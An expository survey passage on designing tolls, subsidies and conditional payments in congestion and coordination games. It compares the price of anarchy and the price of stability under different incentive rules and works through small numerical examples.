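Paccagnan and colleagues looked for the local toll rule with the lowest price of anarchy in atomic games. Such a rule assigns a toll to every possible cost function, so there are a great many rules to search. They reduced the problem in two steps.

First, they write each cost function as a mix of *basis functions*,

ℓ(n) = α₁b₁(n) + α₂b₂(n) + …, with no negative α.

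For quadratic costs the basis functions are 1, n and n². They prove that some best rule is linear, in the sense that the toll on a mix is the same mix of the basis functions' tolls. This makes sense because a road with cost 3n is no different to a driver from three stretches in a row with cost n each, and a local rule has to toll each stretch separately. So the designer needs only one toll for each basis function. (The toll itself need not rise in a straight line with traffic.)

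The second step finds each of these tolls with a *linear program*, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints and which computers solve quickly. Let f(n) = b(n) + τ(n) be what each of n users bears in cost and toll together. For games with at most N agents, the unknowns are f(1), …, f(N) and a number ρ. The program makes ρ as large as possible while keeping

b(r + t)·(r + t) − ρ·b(r + s)·(r + s) + s·f(r + s) − t·f(r + s + 1) ≥ 0

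for all whole numbers r, s and t that are not negative and add up to between 1 and N. Here r agents use the resource both at equilibrium and in the best outcome, s use it only at equilibrium, and t use it only in the best outcome.

We can add up the constraints over all resources in a game, weighted by their α. The first terms sum to SC(a*) and the second terms to ρ·SC(a). The last two terms sum to what the agents bear at equilibrium minus what they would bear by switching, one at a time, to their actions in the best outcome. This difference can't be positive at an equilibrium, so SC(a*) ≥ ρ·SC(a) and the price of anarchy is at most 1/ρ. Paccagnan and colleagues show that this bound is exact and that no local rule does better.

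With two agents and b(n) = n, we can solve the program by hand. Three constraints matter:

- r = 0, s = 0, t = 1 gives f(1) ≤ 1.
- r = 0, s = 1, t = 1 gives f(2) ≤ f(1) + 1 − ρ.
- r = 1, s = 1, t = 0 gives 4ρ ≤ 1 + f(2).

Together they give 5ρ ≤ 3, so the best value is ρ = 3/5, with f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 7/5. The price of anarchy is then 5/3. With two agents, it is 2 without a toll and 3 with the marginal-cost toll.

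Users who share receive a subsidy under this f, since 7/5 is less than their cost of 2. Multiplying every f by the same number doesn't change anyone's choice, and multiplying by 5/3 turns the subsidy into a toll. A lone user then pays 2/3, and two users who share pay 1/3 each.

So this toll falls as a resource gets more crowded, while the marginal-cost toll rises. Moving from an empty resource to a shared one raises what a user bears by 40%, compared with 100% without a toll and 200% under the marginal-cost toll. Bad equilibria survive because the resources that agents ought to move to are crowded, so agents are more willing to move when crowding adds less to what they bear. In the detour example, each driver bears 5 on her detour under this toll and would bear 7/3 by going direct, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

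For any number of agents, Paccagnan and colleagues report these prices of anarchy:

| Highest degree of the cost functions | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed local toll | Best local toll | Global toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |

The fixed toll differs from resource to resource but does not change with traffic, so drivers can know the price before they set out. It can be as simple as 3α, which is the best fixed local toll when the cost is αn² + βn + γ. But when costs rise more steeply, a toll that varies with traffic does much better. For polynomial costs of degree 6, the price of anarchy is about 968 with the best local toll that varies with traffic and 3,326 with the best fixed one.

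The global tolls in the last column use information about the whole game but perform only slightly better than local tolls. Paccagnan and colleagues explain why local tolls cannot guarantee a price of anarchy below 2.012 for affine costs. In some games with identical servers, each agent can use only some of the servers, and the price of anarchy is already 2.012 without a toll. Identical servers carry identical local tolls, so the tolls give an agent no new reason to prefer one to another.

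### The computational limit

When costs are affine, even a designer with full information can only use taxes to guarantee a total cost of at most twice the minimum. Paccagnan and Gairing prove that telling agents what to do would not improve this worst-case guarantee, because a better outcome can be too hard to compute.

Their result concerns algorithms that run in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. It assumes P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems have no such algorithm even though a proposed solution is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it holds, no polynomial-time algorithm that assigns actions to the agents directly can always get within a factor smaller than K of the lowest social cost, where

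K = the largest value of E[P·ℓ(P)] / (x·ℓ(x)) over all whole numbers x ≥ 1.

Here P is a random number of users with a Poisson distribution of mean x, which is roughly the distribution when many agents each have a small chance of turning up. K compares the expected cost when users arrive at random with the cost when exactly x arrive. For polynomial costs of degree d, K is a Bell number, the number of ways to divide d + 1 objects into groups. That gives 2, 5 and 15 for degrees 1, 2 and 3, as in the last column of the table.

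A small example shows where the randomness comes from. Two agents each need two of four servers, and every server takes one second per user. The servers can be split into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, or into {1, 3} and {2, 4}. If the agents take the two halves of the same split, every server has one user and the total time is 4 seconds. If they take halves of different splits, they share one server and leave another idle, and the total is 6 seconds. With h agents and similar splits into h parts, the ratio of the second total to the first is 2 − 1/h, which approaches 2 as h grows.

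Paccagnan and Gairing link many such blocks together, so that one choice by an agent counts in several blocks. Finding choices that match in every block then amounts to solving a colouring puzzle known to be NP-hard. An algorithm that always got closer than K could distinguish the games in which everyone can match from those in which hardly anyone can, and so solve the puzzle.

Taxes do as well as this limit allows. The designer first draws up a plan that gives each agent a probability for each of its actions. Let vₑ be the expected number of users on resource e under the plan, and let pₑ(v) be the expected total cost on e if the number of users is Poisson with mean v. The best plan minimises Σ pₑ(vₑ), which is a convex problem and so has a fast solution. The designer then chooses tolls such that what each user bears, fₑ(n), satisfies

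n·fₑ(n) − vₑ·fₑ(n + 1) = n·ℓₑ(n) − pₑ(vₑ) for every n.

At an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to its action in the plan. Adding these conditions over all agents shows that the left-hand sides, summed over all resources, are at most zero. The sum of the right-hand sides is therefore also at most zero, so SC(a) ≤ Σ pₑ(vₑ). The plan minimises this sum, so the sum is at most Σ pₑ(nₑ*), where nₑ* is the number of users of resource e in the best outcome. By the definition of K, Σ pₑ(nₑ*) is at most K·SC(a*).

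When ℓ(n) = n, we have p(v) = v² + v, and f(n) = n + v satisfies the equation. The toll is therefore v, the marginal-cost toll for the planned number of users, and it stays fixed whatever the agents do. Fixing it in advance gives a price of anarchy of 2, while letting it vary with traffic gives 3. In the detour example, the plan sends both drivers direct, so each direct road carries a toll of 1 and the other roads are free. A driver on a detour bears 4 and would bear 3 by going direct, so she switches. To make such a plan, the designer must know every agent's available actions. A local toll is almost as good and does not require this knowledge.

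The guarantee also covers no-regret learners, so a designer who can command the agents can compute a good assignment by simulating learners who pay the taxes and using the best round. She can get the cost of that assignment as close to K times the lowest cost as she likes.

Paccagnan and Gairing conclude that, in the worst case, no other tractable intervention, such as giving information, can beat taxes. The three companies have only eight possible outcomes between them, so anyone can find the best one by checking them all. The limit is also much closer to 1 when congestion is only a small part of the cost. If costs are αn + β and congestion makes up at most a tenth of what a lone user incurs, K is at most 1.1. For the Bureau of Public Roads formula with the values in standard test networks such as Sioux Falls, K is close to 1. The taxes also work on road networks, but nobody has shown that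 road networks are as hard as the games in the proof.

The limit can also prevent a designer from using good equilibria that already exist. For costs of degree 4, the price of stability without taxes is about 4.4, meaning every such game has an equilibrium within that factor of the best outcome. But K is 52, and if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can reliably find such an equilibrium.

### Protecting against the worst equilibrium can spoil the best one

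Chandan and colleagues prove that, when costs are convex and never fall with use, the local toll with the lowest price of anarchy has a price of stability equal to it. In some games, therefore, even the best equilibrium under this toll is as inefficient as the price of anarchy allows.

The two-agent toll computed above shows how this happens. Company 1 always uses a fast server, which takes one second per user. Company 2 can share it or use a slow server of its own, which takes 1.5 seconds per user. If they share, each company takes 2 seconds and the total is 4. If they don't, the total is 2.5. Without a toll, company 2 chooses the slow server, which is the best outcome. The toll scales with a server's time per user, so the toll for a lone user on the slow server is 1.5 times 2/3, or 1. Company 2's time plus toll would then be 2 + 1/3 on the fast server and 1.5 + 1 on the slow one, so it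 shares, and this is the only equilibrium. The toll has raised the total time by 60%. If the slow server took just above 1.4 seconds per user, the ratio of the total with the toll to the best total would be almost 5/3, the price of anarchy of this rule.

When crowding counts for less, agents leave bad equilibria more readily, but they also become too willing to share. The marginal-cost toll leads to the efficient choice in this case, because company 2 would face a total cost of 3 if it shared. A similar construction shows why the marginal-cost toll is the only local toll with a price of stability of 1. If a toll differs from the marginal cost at any level of use, there is a game in which one agent chooses whether to join a resource and the toll leads it to make the inefficient choice.

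| Costs | Toll | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | None | 2.50 | 1.58 |
| Affine | Marginal-cost | 3.00 | 1 |
| Affine | Best local | 2.012 | 2.012 |
| Quadratic | None | 9.58 | 2.36 |
| Quadratic | Marginal-cost | 13.00 | 1 |
| Quadratic | Best local | 5.101 | 5.101 |

Some compromises between these rules do better on both measures than having no toll. For affine costs, Chandan and colleagues find a toll that keeps the price of anarchy at 2.50 and lowers the price of stability to at most 1.42. For quadratic costs, they lower the price of stability to at most 1.16 without raising the price of anarchy above its value without a toll. For costs of degree 4, another toll cuts the price of anarchy from 268 to 89 while leaving the price of stability at 4.4. Chandan and colleagues leave open whether global tolls face the same trade-off.

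The two numbers in a row may come from different games. Without tolls, any affine game with a price of anarchy of 2.5 has a price of stability of 1. The game with the three companies is an example, since its compact outcome is both optimal and stable. Chandan and colleagues also generated 100,000 random affine games with four agents and ten resources. Here too, games whose worst equilibrium was very bad tended to have a good best equilibrium. None of the games came close to the theoretical worst case, so a designer who chooses a toll for its price of anarchy may be guarding against games that rarely occur.

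Which toll is better depends largely on whether the designer can influence which equilibrium the agents reach. If the three companies can agree to switch together, the marginal-cost toll is attractive because it guarantees that the best outcome will hold once they reach it. If the agents cannot coordinate and might reach any equilibrium, the toll with the lowest price of anarchy is safer, at least once they have reached one. Chandan's dissertation, *Strategic Mechanisms in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2022), shows that tolls with the best price of anarchy can perform arbitrarily badly before then.

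## Choosing between taxes and subsidies when agents respond differently to money

A payment worth half an hour to everyone who takes road A has the same effect on traffic as the fixed half-hour toll on road B, because drivers who must take one of the two roads care only about the difference between them. The designer could also charge each B driver the equivalent of a quarter of an hour and give the money to A drivers. This balances the budget and is the same as collecting the full toll and sharing the revenue equally among all drivers.

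Ferguson and colleagues prove a version of this that works on any network. A driver on a road bears ℓ + τ, the travel time plus the charge. Replacing τ with λτ + (λ − 1)ℓ multiplies this total by λ. If the designer does this on every road, the totals for all routes change in the same proportion, so identical drivers keep their routes. For a road with travel time ax + b, the marginal-cost toll makes drivers bear 2ax + b. With λ = 1/2, this becomes ax + b/2, so the toll becomes a subsidy equal to half the travel time of the empty road. In the two-road example, the subsidy is zero on B and half an hour on A.

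### Who pays and who travels

Every driver bears a burden of an hour under the toll and half an hour under the subsidy, which the designer pays for. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that the designer could avoid losing revenue by offering the subsidy as a rebate on a fixed fee that people choose to pay.

The toll and the subsidy no longer have the same effect if people can stay at home. Suppose someone values the trip at 40 minutes. Under the toll, travel time plus any toll comes to the equivalent of an hour on either road, so she stays at home. Under the subsidy, travel time minus any subsidy comes to half an hour, so she goes. Traffic on B stays the same, so her decision adds an hour-long journey on A for a trip worth only 40 minutes.

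*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) considers a single road that takes x hours when a share x of the population uses it. The value people place on the trip is spread evenly between zero and one hour. Without a toll, half the population travels, and the net value (the value of trips minus the time spent) averages 1/8 of an hour per person, including those who stay home. The marginal-cost toll cuts travel to a third of the population and raises net value to 1/6 of an hour, the highest possible. A subsidy worth 15 minutes would lower it to about 0.04 hours, because too many people use the road even without one.

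### A limit on the size of each payment

Ferguson and colleagues also compare tolls and subsidies when the designer may not charge or pay more than β times a road's travel time, ℓ. A toll can then raise the burden on drivers from ℓ to at most (1 + β)ℓ, and a subsidy can lower it to no less than (1 − β)ℓ. Route choices depend on the ratios between the burdens of different roads, which a toll can change by a factor of at most 1 + β and a subsidy by at most 1/(1 − β). The subsidy's factor is larger for every β between 0 and 1. At β = 1/2, for example, the factors are 1.5 for the toll and 2 for the subsidy.

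The designer can therefore rescale any permitted toll into a permitted subsidy with the same effect. So for identical agents, the best subsidy is at least as good as the best toll under the same β, and it is strictly better if every optimal subsidy uses the full allowance. On the two roads with β = 1/2, the toll on B can be at most x/2. At that toll, two thirds of the drivers take B, where travel time plus toll is 1.5x = 1, and the average journey takes 0.778 hours. A subsidy of 1/2 on A is within the limit and lowers the average to 0.75 hours.

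For all non-atomic networks with affine costs, the worst-case ratios are as follows.

| Limit β | Price of anarchy, best toll | Price of anarchy, best subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 0.25 | 1.164 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1.067 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The difference grows when congestion rises more steeply. Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2019) point out in *Carrots or Sticks?* that if B takes xᵖ hours, the toll that gives the best split is p times B's travel time, while the equivalent subsidy is only p/(p + 1) times A's. For p = 4, the multipliers are 4 and 0.8.

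But the toll and the subsidy in that example are both worth 48 minutes. The toll looks larger because it is charged on a 12-minute journey, while the subsidy goes to people who drive for an hour. If the limit were a fixed amount on any road, such as half an hour, a toll and a subsidy would do equally well on the original two roads. The theorem's advantage for subsidies holds only where the limit rises with travel time.

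### Misjudging how much drivers mind paying

Suppose a driver bears her travel time plus s times the charge, where s is her price sensitivity. The designer has assumed s = 1. Someone in a hurry might have s = 0.5, and someone short of money might have s = 2. If all drivers share the same s, the average journey times on the two roads are:

| Incentive | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed toll of 1/2 on B, or subsidy of 1/2 on A | 0.8125 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
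| Fixed toll of 0.4 on B, or subsidy of 0.4 on A | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Toll of x on B | 0.778 | 0.75 | 0.778 |

At s = 2, the fixed toll of 1/2 empties road B, and the outcome is as bad as with no toll. Lowering the fixed toll to 0.4 is a reasonable hedge, but the toll that varies with traffic does better in both misjudged cases. The varying toll falls as drivers leave B, which partly corrects an overreaction.

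The subsidy of 1/2 and the toll of x are rescaled versions of each other, and they have the same effect when s = 1. For other values of s their effects differ, because s multiplies the money but not the time. With the toll, drivers compare (1 + s)x with 1, so the weight on B's travel time ranges from 1.5 to 3 as s goes from 0.5 to 2. With the subsidy, they compare x with 1 − s/2, which is like putting a weight of 1/(1 − s/2) on B's travel time, and that weight ranges from 1.33 to infinity.

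Ferguson and colleagues prove that this is a general disadvantage of subsidies. They limit the incentives so that the best toll and the best subsidy perform equally well when agents are identical. When sensitivities vary, the subsidy is never better, and it is strictly worse in any class of games where greater variation worsens outcomes even under the best incentive. In their example of a five-road network with two equally large groups of drivers, both instruments reduce the price of anarchy from 1.465 to 1 if everyone has s = 1. If one group has s = 2 and the other has s = 0.5, the price of anarchy is 1.04 with the toll and 1.32 with the subsidy.

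A designer who faces both a limit and unequal sensitivities has to trade off the two effects. For parallel roads with affine costs, Ferguson and colleagues find that the two instruments are equally good when the limit is β = 1/S_U, where sensitivities lie between S_L and S_U and are scaled so that S_L·S_U = 1. Subsidies have the better guarantee below that limit, and tolls have the better guarantee above it. The table shows the average time on the two roads under their best rules, at the worst sensitivity between 0.5 and 2.

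| Limit β | Best toll | Best subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| 0.5 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 0.755 | 0.840 |

The subsidy stops improving once the limit β reaches 0.4, because a larger payment would do more harm at a sensitivity of s = 2 than good at s = 0.5. If sensitivities ranged from 0.2 to 5, tolls would already outperform subsidies at any limit above 0.2.

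### Very large tolls

The toll column keeps improving because a large enough toll makes travel time almost irrelevant to the driver's choice. This is the idea behind the universal toll of Brown and Marden, in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*. They charge

τ(x) = κ·[ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x)],

which is κ times the road's full marginal cost, including the driver's own travel time. When κ is large, drivers effectively compare routes by marginal cost alone, and they agree on the ranking however much or little each of them minds paying. As κ grows, total travel time approaches the minimum on any non-atomic network whose travel times are convex, smooth and never fall with traffic. The designer doesn't need to know the layout, the demand or the sensitivities, as long as every driver's sensitivity is above some positive minimum S_L. If drivers share a single unknown sensitivity,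 the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/(κS_L).

When κ = 10, the tolls on the two roads are 20x on B and 10 on A. The average journey takes 0.752 hours at s = 0.5 and 0.750 hours at s = 2. Smaller tolls can also work well. Brown and Marden simulated 2,314 routing problems on variations of a 13-road network, and at κ = 0.5 the price of anarchy was below 1.01 in three quarters of them. They caution that worse cases on these networks may exist.

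The problem is the size of the tolls. With κ = 10, every driver on the two roads pays the equivalent of about ten hours for a journey of an hour or less. Spending 2.5% of the revenue on collecting the toll would cancel the whole saving in travel time. Brown and Marden also note that very large tolls could persuade some people not to travel.

A designer who knows the network can avoid most of this by subtracting 10 from both tolls, which leaves every driver's choice unchanged. Road A is then free, and B costs 20x − 10. Traffic settles just above x = 1/2, where drivers on B pay about 55 minutes' worth if s = 0.5 and 15 minutes' worth if s = 2. So the charge on this network can be modest, but it has to rise steeply with traffic to reach the level these drivers respond to.

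Ferguson and colleagues prove that no local subsidy can match the universal toll by bringing the price of anarchy to 1 for every mix of sensitivities, however much the designer spends. To outweigh differences in travel time, the payments would have to be very large, and they would have to be smaller where an extra driver does more harm. An extra driver does twice as much harm on two identical stretches of road in a row as on one, so the payment for the pair should be smaller. But a local rule has to pay twice as much for the pair, which rewards drivers for taking the longer route. A local toll also doubles for the pair, as the designer wants, because the harm doubles.

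The impossibility does not apply to a designer who knows the layout. She could subtract 20 from both tolls instead of 10, which would mean paying drivers 20 − 20x on B and 10 on A. Drivers would choose the same routes as under the universal toll. But she would be offering ten hours' worth of money for a trip of an hour or less, so people with no reason to travel would come to collect it.

### Taxes that make matters worse

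A toll can make traffic worse. *Robust Methods for Influencing Strategic Behavior* (Brown, 2018) gives an example on the Braess network, where a fixed toll equivalent to an hour of travel discourages drivers from using a shortcut that takes no time. With full traffic, this works as well as the marginal-cost toll. But with a tenth of the traffic, the route through the shortcut would take only 12 minutes, and the toll diverts drivers to routes that take 63.

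The marginal-cost toll adjusts to traffic, but it can still do harm when drivers differ. Suppose 50 commuters can take road B or a 90-minute detour, and 100 business travellers can take B or another road that always takes an hour. B takes an hour with 100 drivers and proportionally less with fewer. Without a toll, B fills up until it takes an hour, so everyone travels for an hour and the total is 150 hours. The lowest possible total is 125 hours, with only the commuters on B, and the marginal-cost toll achieves it if everyone has s = 1.

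Now suppose that employers pay the business travellers' tolls, so all 100 of these drivers ignore the charge and take B. A commuter who joined them would spend an hour on the road and pay a toll worth another hour, so the commuters take the detour. The total rises to 175 hours because the toll diverts only the drivers with the worst alternative.

Brown and Marden (2019) prove in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* that if networks are complex enough and drivers diverse enough, any local toll rule that reduces travel time on one network must increase it on another. This includes the universal toll. A high enough κ brings traffic close to the optimum on each network, but no single κ is safe on all of them. The result does not apply to parallel roads that everyone can use. For these, Brown and Marden identify all the tolls that never increase travel time, which are generalised versions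 of the marginal-cost toll.

The designer needs to know something about the road layout to rule out harm elsewhere, and information about the drivers also helps. Brown shows that the designer can bring selfish routing as close to the optimum as she likes if she can charge different types of driver different prices and separate the types finely enough. In the example, a higher toll for business travellers would work, provided they paid it themselves.

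### When the incentive uses up resources

So far, money that changes hands has counted as neither a gain nor a loss. In practice, administration uses up some of it, and a designer can spend more on changing behaviour than the change is worth. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues study this in models where people learn by imitating one another (*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, 2025; *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, 2026).

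In the simplest version, N people meet in pairs. Each person either cooperates, which costs her c and gives the other person a larger benefit b, or defects, which costs nothing. People tend to copy those who earn more, and w measures how strongly earnings influence them. An institution spends θ on each cooperator, who receives aθ, so part of the money is lost if a is below 1. A population of cooperators gains b − c − (1 − a)θ per person.

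Earlier work on these models looked for the cheapest reward that achieves a target level of cooperation. If p is the long-run frequency of cooperation, the model gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] = w·(N − 1)·[aθ − c − b/(N − 1)],

so the cheapest reward is the smallest θ that makes p high enough. Take 100 people with b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8, and let imitation be weak, with w = 0.01. Here welfare is p times the net gain per person in a population of cooperators, since a population of defectors earns nothing.

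| Reward θ | Long-run cooperation | Average welfare per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 1.8 | 60% | 0.39 |
| 4.05 | 90% | 0.17 |

The cheapest way to reach 90% cooperation leaves people worse off than no reward at all, and welfare is highest at about 60% cooperation. If no money were lost (a = 1), more cooperation would always be better, and an institution that stopped at the cheapest reward for its target would pay too little rather than too much.

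Nguyen and colleagues measure welfare differently, starting with a single cooperator or a single defector and adding up welfare for as long as both types are present. By this measure, the best reward is either zero or close to the level at which aθ just cancels the cooperator's disadvantage, c + b/(N − 1). Welfare is not counted once everyone cooperates, so rewards that keep the population mixed for longer score higher. With 100 people, a = 1 and very strong imitation, measured welfare drops by about 40% when θ rises just above the break-even level, even though the payments cancel out and cooperation becomes more likely to take over. The general finding that the cheapest reward and the best one can differ is more reliable than the exact optimum.

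Nguyen and colleagues also compare rewards with punishments. The institution spends θ to punish a defector, who loses âθ, so the total loss is (1 + â)θ. (A toll is much less wasteful, because the designer keeps what the driver pays.) They match each punishment with a reward that changes the difference in earnings between cooperators and defectors by the same amount. The reward gives at least as much welfare at every strength of incentive if and only if

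a ≥ â(1 + H) / [H + 1/(N − 1) + â·(1 + 2H + 1/(N − 1))],

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). With 100 people and a = â, this holds whenever at least 9% of the money spent on rewards gets through. A reward with a = 0.3 passes the test against a punishment with â = 0.45 but fails it against one with â = 0.6, which does better at intermediate strengths. With a above about 0.54, a reward wins against any punishment.

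This comparison also leaves out the time when everyone cooperates. Punishment is at its best then, because the institution has nobody to punish and spends nothing, whereas under a reward scheme it must keep paying every member of the population. With a = â = 0.8, the formula favours rewards at every strength. If the comparison uses long-run frequencies instead, as in the table above, punishment gives higher welfare once cooperation exceeds 90%.

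## Removing a bad equilibrium with small or conditional payments

Rewards can cost much less, and sometimes nothing, when the good outcome is already an equilibrium, because the designer only has to keep the agents from settling on a worse one.

### The repair game

Balcan and colleagues describe two agents who each maintain one component of a system that works only if both components work. Each component works with probability 0.5, or with certainty if its owner repairs it at a cost of 0.3. If the system fails, each agent loses 1. The table shows the expected costs of agent 1 and agent 2, in that order.

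| | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does nothing | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.80 |
| Agent 1 repairs | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.30 |

If both agents repair, one who stopped would raise her cost from 0.3 to 0.5. If neither repairs, an agent who repaired alone would pay 0.3 to lower the risk of failure by only 0.25, so her cost would rise from 0.75 to 0.8. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. Their total costs are 0.6 and 1.5, so the price of anarchy is 2.5 and the price of stability is 1.

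A subsidy of just over 0.05 per repair removes the bad equilibrium, because repairing alone then costs slightly less than 0.75. Each agent then repairs regardless of what the other does, and the designer pays just over 0.10 in total.

The designer can halve this bill by subsidising only agent 1. She will repair in any case, so agent 2 has to choose between a cost of 0.3 and one of 0.5, and he repairs too. Balcan and colleagues prove that a total subsidy below 0.05 can't remove the bad equilibrium. In general, if component i works with probability pᵢ and costs Cᵢ to repair, and both outcomes are equilibria, the threshold is the smaller of

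C₁ − (1 − p₁)p₂ and C₂ − (1 − p₂)p₁,

which is what an agent would lose by being the only one to repair.

The designer can also promise to pay each agent just over 0.05 for repairing, but only if the other agent does not repair. Repairing is again the better choice whatever the other does. Both agents therefore repair, so neither meets the condition and the designer pays nothing.

| Measure | Paid when both repair | Most the designer might have to pay | Must an agent predict the other's choice? |
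|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy to both | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| Subsidy to one | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes, the unsubsidised agent |
| Conditional promise to both | 0 | 0.05 | No |

The promise also makes it cheap to allow for error in the estimated repair cost. If a repair actually costs 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.15 and a subsidy of 0.06 is too small to work. A designer who is unsure of the cost could promise 0.2 and still expect to pay nothing, whereas a subsidy of 0.2 to both agents would cost 0.4 in total.

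Small payments can have much larger effects in longer chains. Suppose ten components must all work, and a repair costs 1/1,024 of what each agent loses in a failure. If nobody repairs, the system works with probability 1/1,024, and a single repair would double that. The benefit to the repairer equals the cost, so doing nothing is an equilibrium, and it costs 1,023 times as much as the best outcome. A tiny subsidy to one agent ends this equilibrium. Once she repairs, the next repair is worth twice its cost to whoever makes it, the one after that four times, and so on.

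### Promises that the designer never has to keep

Monderer and Tennenholtz developed the general theory of such promises, which they call *k-implementation*. The designer announces an amount Vᵢ(a) ≥ 0 that agent i will receive if the outcome is a. These promises implement a set of outcomes O if agents who avoid dominated actions always reach an outcome in O. They are a k-implementation of O if the designer also pays at most k in total in every outcome that such agents can reach.

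For a single target outcome z, in a finite game where every agent has at least two actions, the lowest possible k is

k(z) = Σ [cᵢ(z) − the lowest cost agent i could reach by switching alone from z],

summed over all agents. The designer offers agent i nothing unless it plays zᵢ. If all the others play their part of z, agent i receives exactly what it could have gained by switching. If they do anything else, it receives enough to make zᵢ its best choice anyway. With these promises zᵢ is dominant for every agent, so everyone plays z, and only the payments for z itself fall due. The designer can't offer less at z, because some agent would then do better by switching.

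At a Nash equilibrium every term in the sum is zero, so an outcome has a zero-cost implementation exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. The even split of the four cars is not an equilibrium. Implementing it takes payments worth 2 units of time, because each of the two cars on A would save 1 by switching.

*Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) applies the formula to a model of Manhattan in which a robotaxi company and a public transport operator compete for passengers. The payment needed for the city's preferred outcome is what the company could gain by changing its fares and routes, plus what the transport operator could gain by changing how often its services run. Calculating each gain is a large optimisation problem, so the paper uses upper bounds, which guarantee that the payment is sufficient. The city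 has to know both operators' costs and revenues well enough to calculate these gains, but it doesn't have to predict which of several equilibria they would reach under every policy it might try.

### What can go wrong with a promise

The agents have to believe that the designer will pay. Zhang (2024), in *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games*, points out that the designer must have the money available even if she expects never to spend it. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example with two service providers, an agent alone on the fast one earns 6, an agent alone on the slow one earns 4, and sharing halves these amounts. They promise each agent 10, so the designer needs a reserve of 10. Promising 1 to the agent who should choose the fast provider and 4 to the other would require a reserve of only 4, because only one of these promises can come due.

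Smaller promises are also harder to abuse. When each agent has a dominant strategy, neither can gain by deviating alone, but two agents can still agree to trigger a payment and share it. If both choose the fast provider, they earn 3 each and collect the bonus of 10, for a total of 16, compared with 10 if they choose different providers. With promises of 1 and 4, triggering a payment would give them a total of only 7 or 8, so they have no reason to collude. In the repair game, collusion is profitable only if the promise exceeds 0.7.

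The designer also has to observe what the agents do, and sometimes what they know. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example where only the agent knows which of two games she is playing. The designer wants her to choose U in the first game and D in the second, which is already an equilibrium. To make this behaviour dominant, the designer must promise at least 7 more for U than for D in the first game, and at least 1 more for D than for U in the second. But the designer sees only the action and has to make the same promises in both games, so it can't meet both conditions with any budget.

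Randomised behaviour raises a similar problem because an observer sees an agent's action but not the probabilities behind it. A system administrator who can read the programs that users submit can check the probabilities directly. Other designers need a device that recommends actions to the agents, which lets them implement any randomised equilibrium at zero cost.

Agents who can commit to paying one another may not need a designer. In the repair game, agent 1 could promise to pay agent 2 just over 0.05 if agent 2 repairs and agent 1 does not. Agent 2 would then repair whatever agent 1 does, agent 1 would do best to repair too, and no money would change hands. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) studies agents who pay one another to stick to an agreed action. A payer will offer up to the most it could lose if the other agent deviated, and the other agent accepts if the offer covers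 what it would gain by deviating.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) acknowledges that promises between agents can create new problems. The agents may disagree about how to divide the gains, and the promise stage may add bad equilibria of its own. The paper proposes a default division, such as equal shares, and a cap on the first promises, after which any agent can end the stage. This keeps any new bad equilibrium close to the original ones. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) examines how the benefits depend on who can make binding promises and in what order.

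### Small budgets, fines and information

Zhang asks how much a designer can achieve with a fixed budget. In his main example, two agents choose among three actions, here called X, Y and Z. The table shows what they earn.

| | Agent 2: X | Agent 2: Y | Agent 2: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: X | 100, 100 | 0, 102 | 0, 102 |
| Agent 1: Y | 102, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: Z | 102, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

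Without payments, the only equilibria are both agents choosing Y and both choosing Z, and the better of these yields 2% of the highest possible total. A designer with a budget below 1 can't improve on this. With a budget of 1, she can pay agent 1 to stay at X while agent 2 plays Y, and the best equilibrium then yields 51%. With a budget of 4, she can pay 2 to each agent when both play X, which makes the best outcome an equilibrium.

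Zhang's payments add a good equilibrium but leave the two bad ones in place. The designer can remove the bad ones with the same budget of 4 by promising additional payments for playing X. Agent 1 gets 1 for playing X if agent 2 plays Y, and 3 if he plays Z. Agent 2 gets 2 for playing X if agent 1 plays Y, and 1 if she plays Z. X is then dominant for both agents, and the designer pays at most 4 in any outcome.

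A designer who can also take money away may need no budget. In Zhang's example, she could tax all earnings at slightly more than 1/51, or about 2%. If both agents play X, she returns the tax. If only one plays X, she gives that agent all the tax, so the one who deviated keeps slightly less than 100. If she refunds nothing at the old equilibria, both playing X becomes the only equilibrium. In the repair game, she could threaten to fine each agent just over 0.05 for doing nothing when the other also does nothing. Both would repair, and neither would pay the fine. The threat needs no reserve, but it requires the power to collect fines, which Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer lacks.

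Fines can also make it more important to see what agents do. Zhang proves that if a designer can only give rewards, and sees the agents' earnings but not their actions, the best equilibrium can be as good as if the designer saw everything. The designer pays the reward only when earnings match those of the target outcome. An agent whose deviation changes anyone's earnings loses the reward, and any other deviation brings no gain. This result concerns the best equilibrium, so bad ones may remain.

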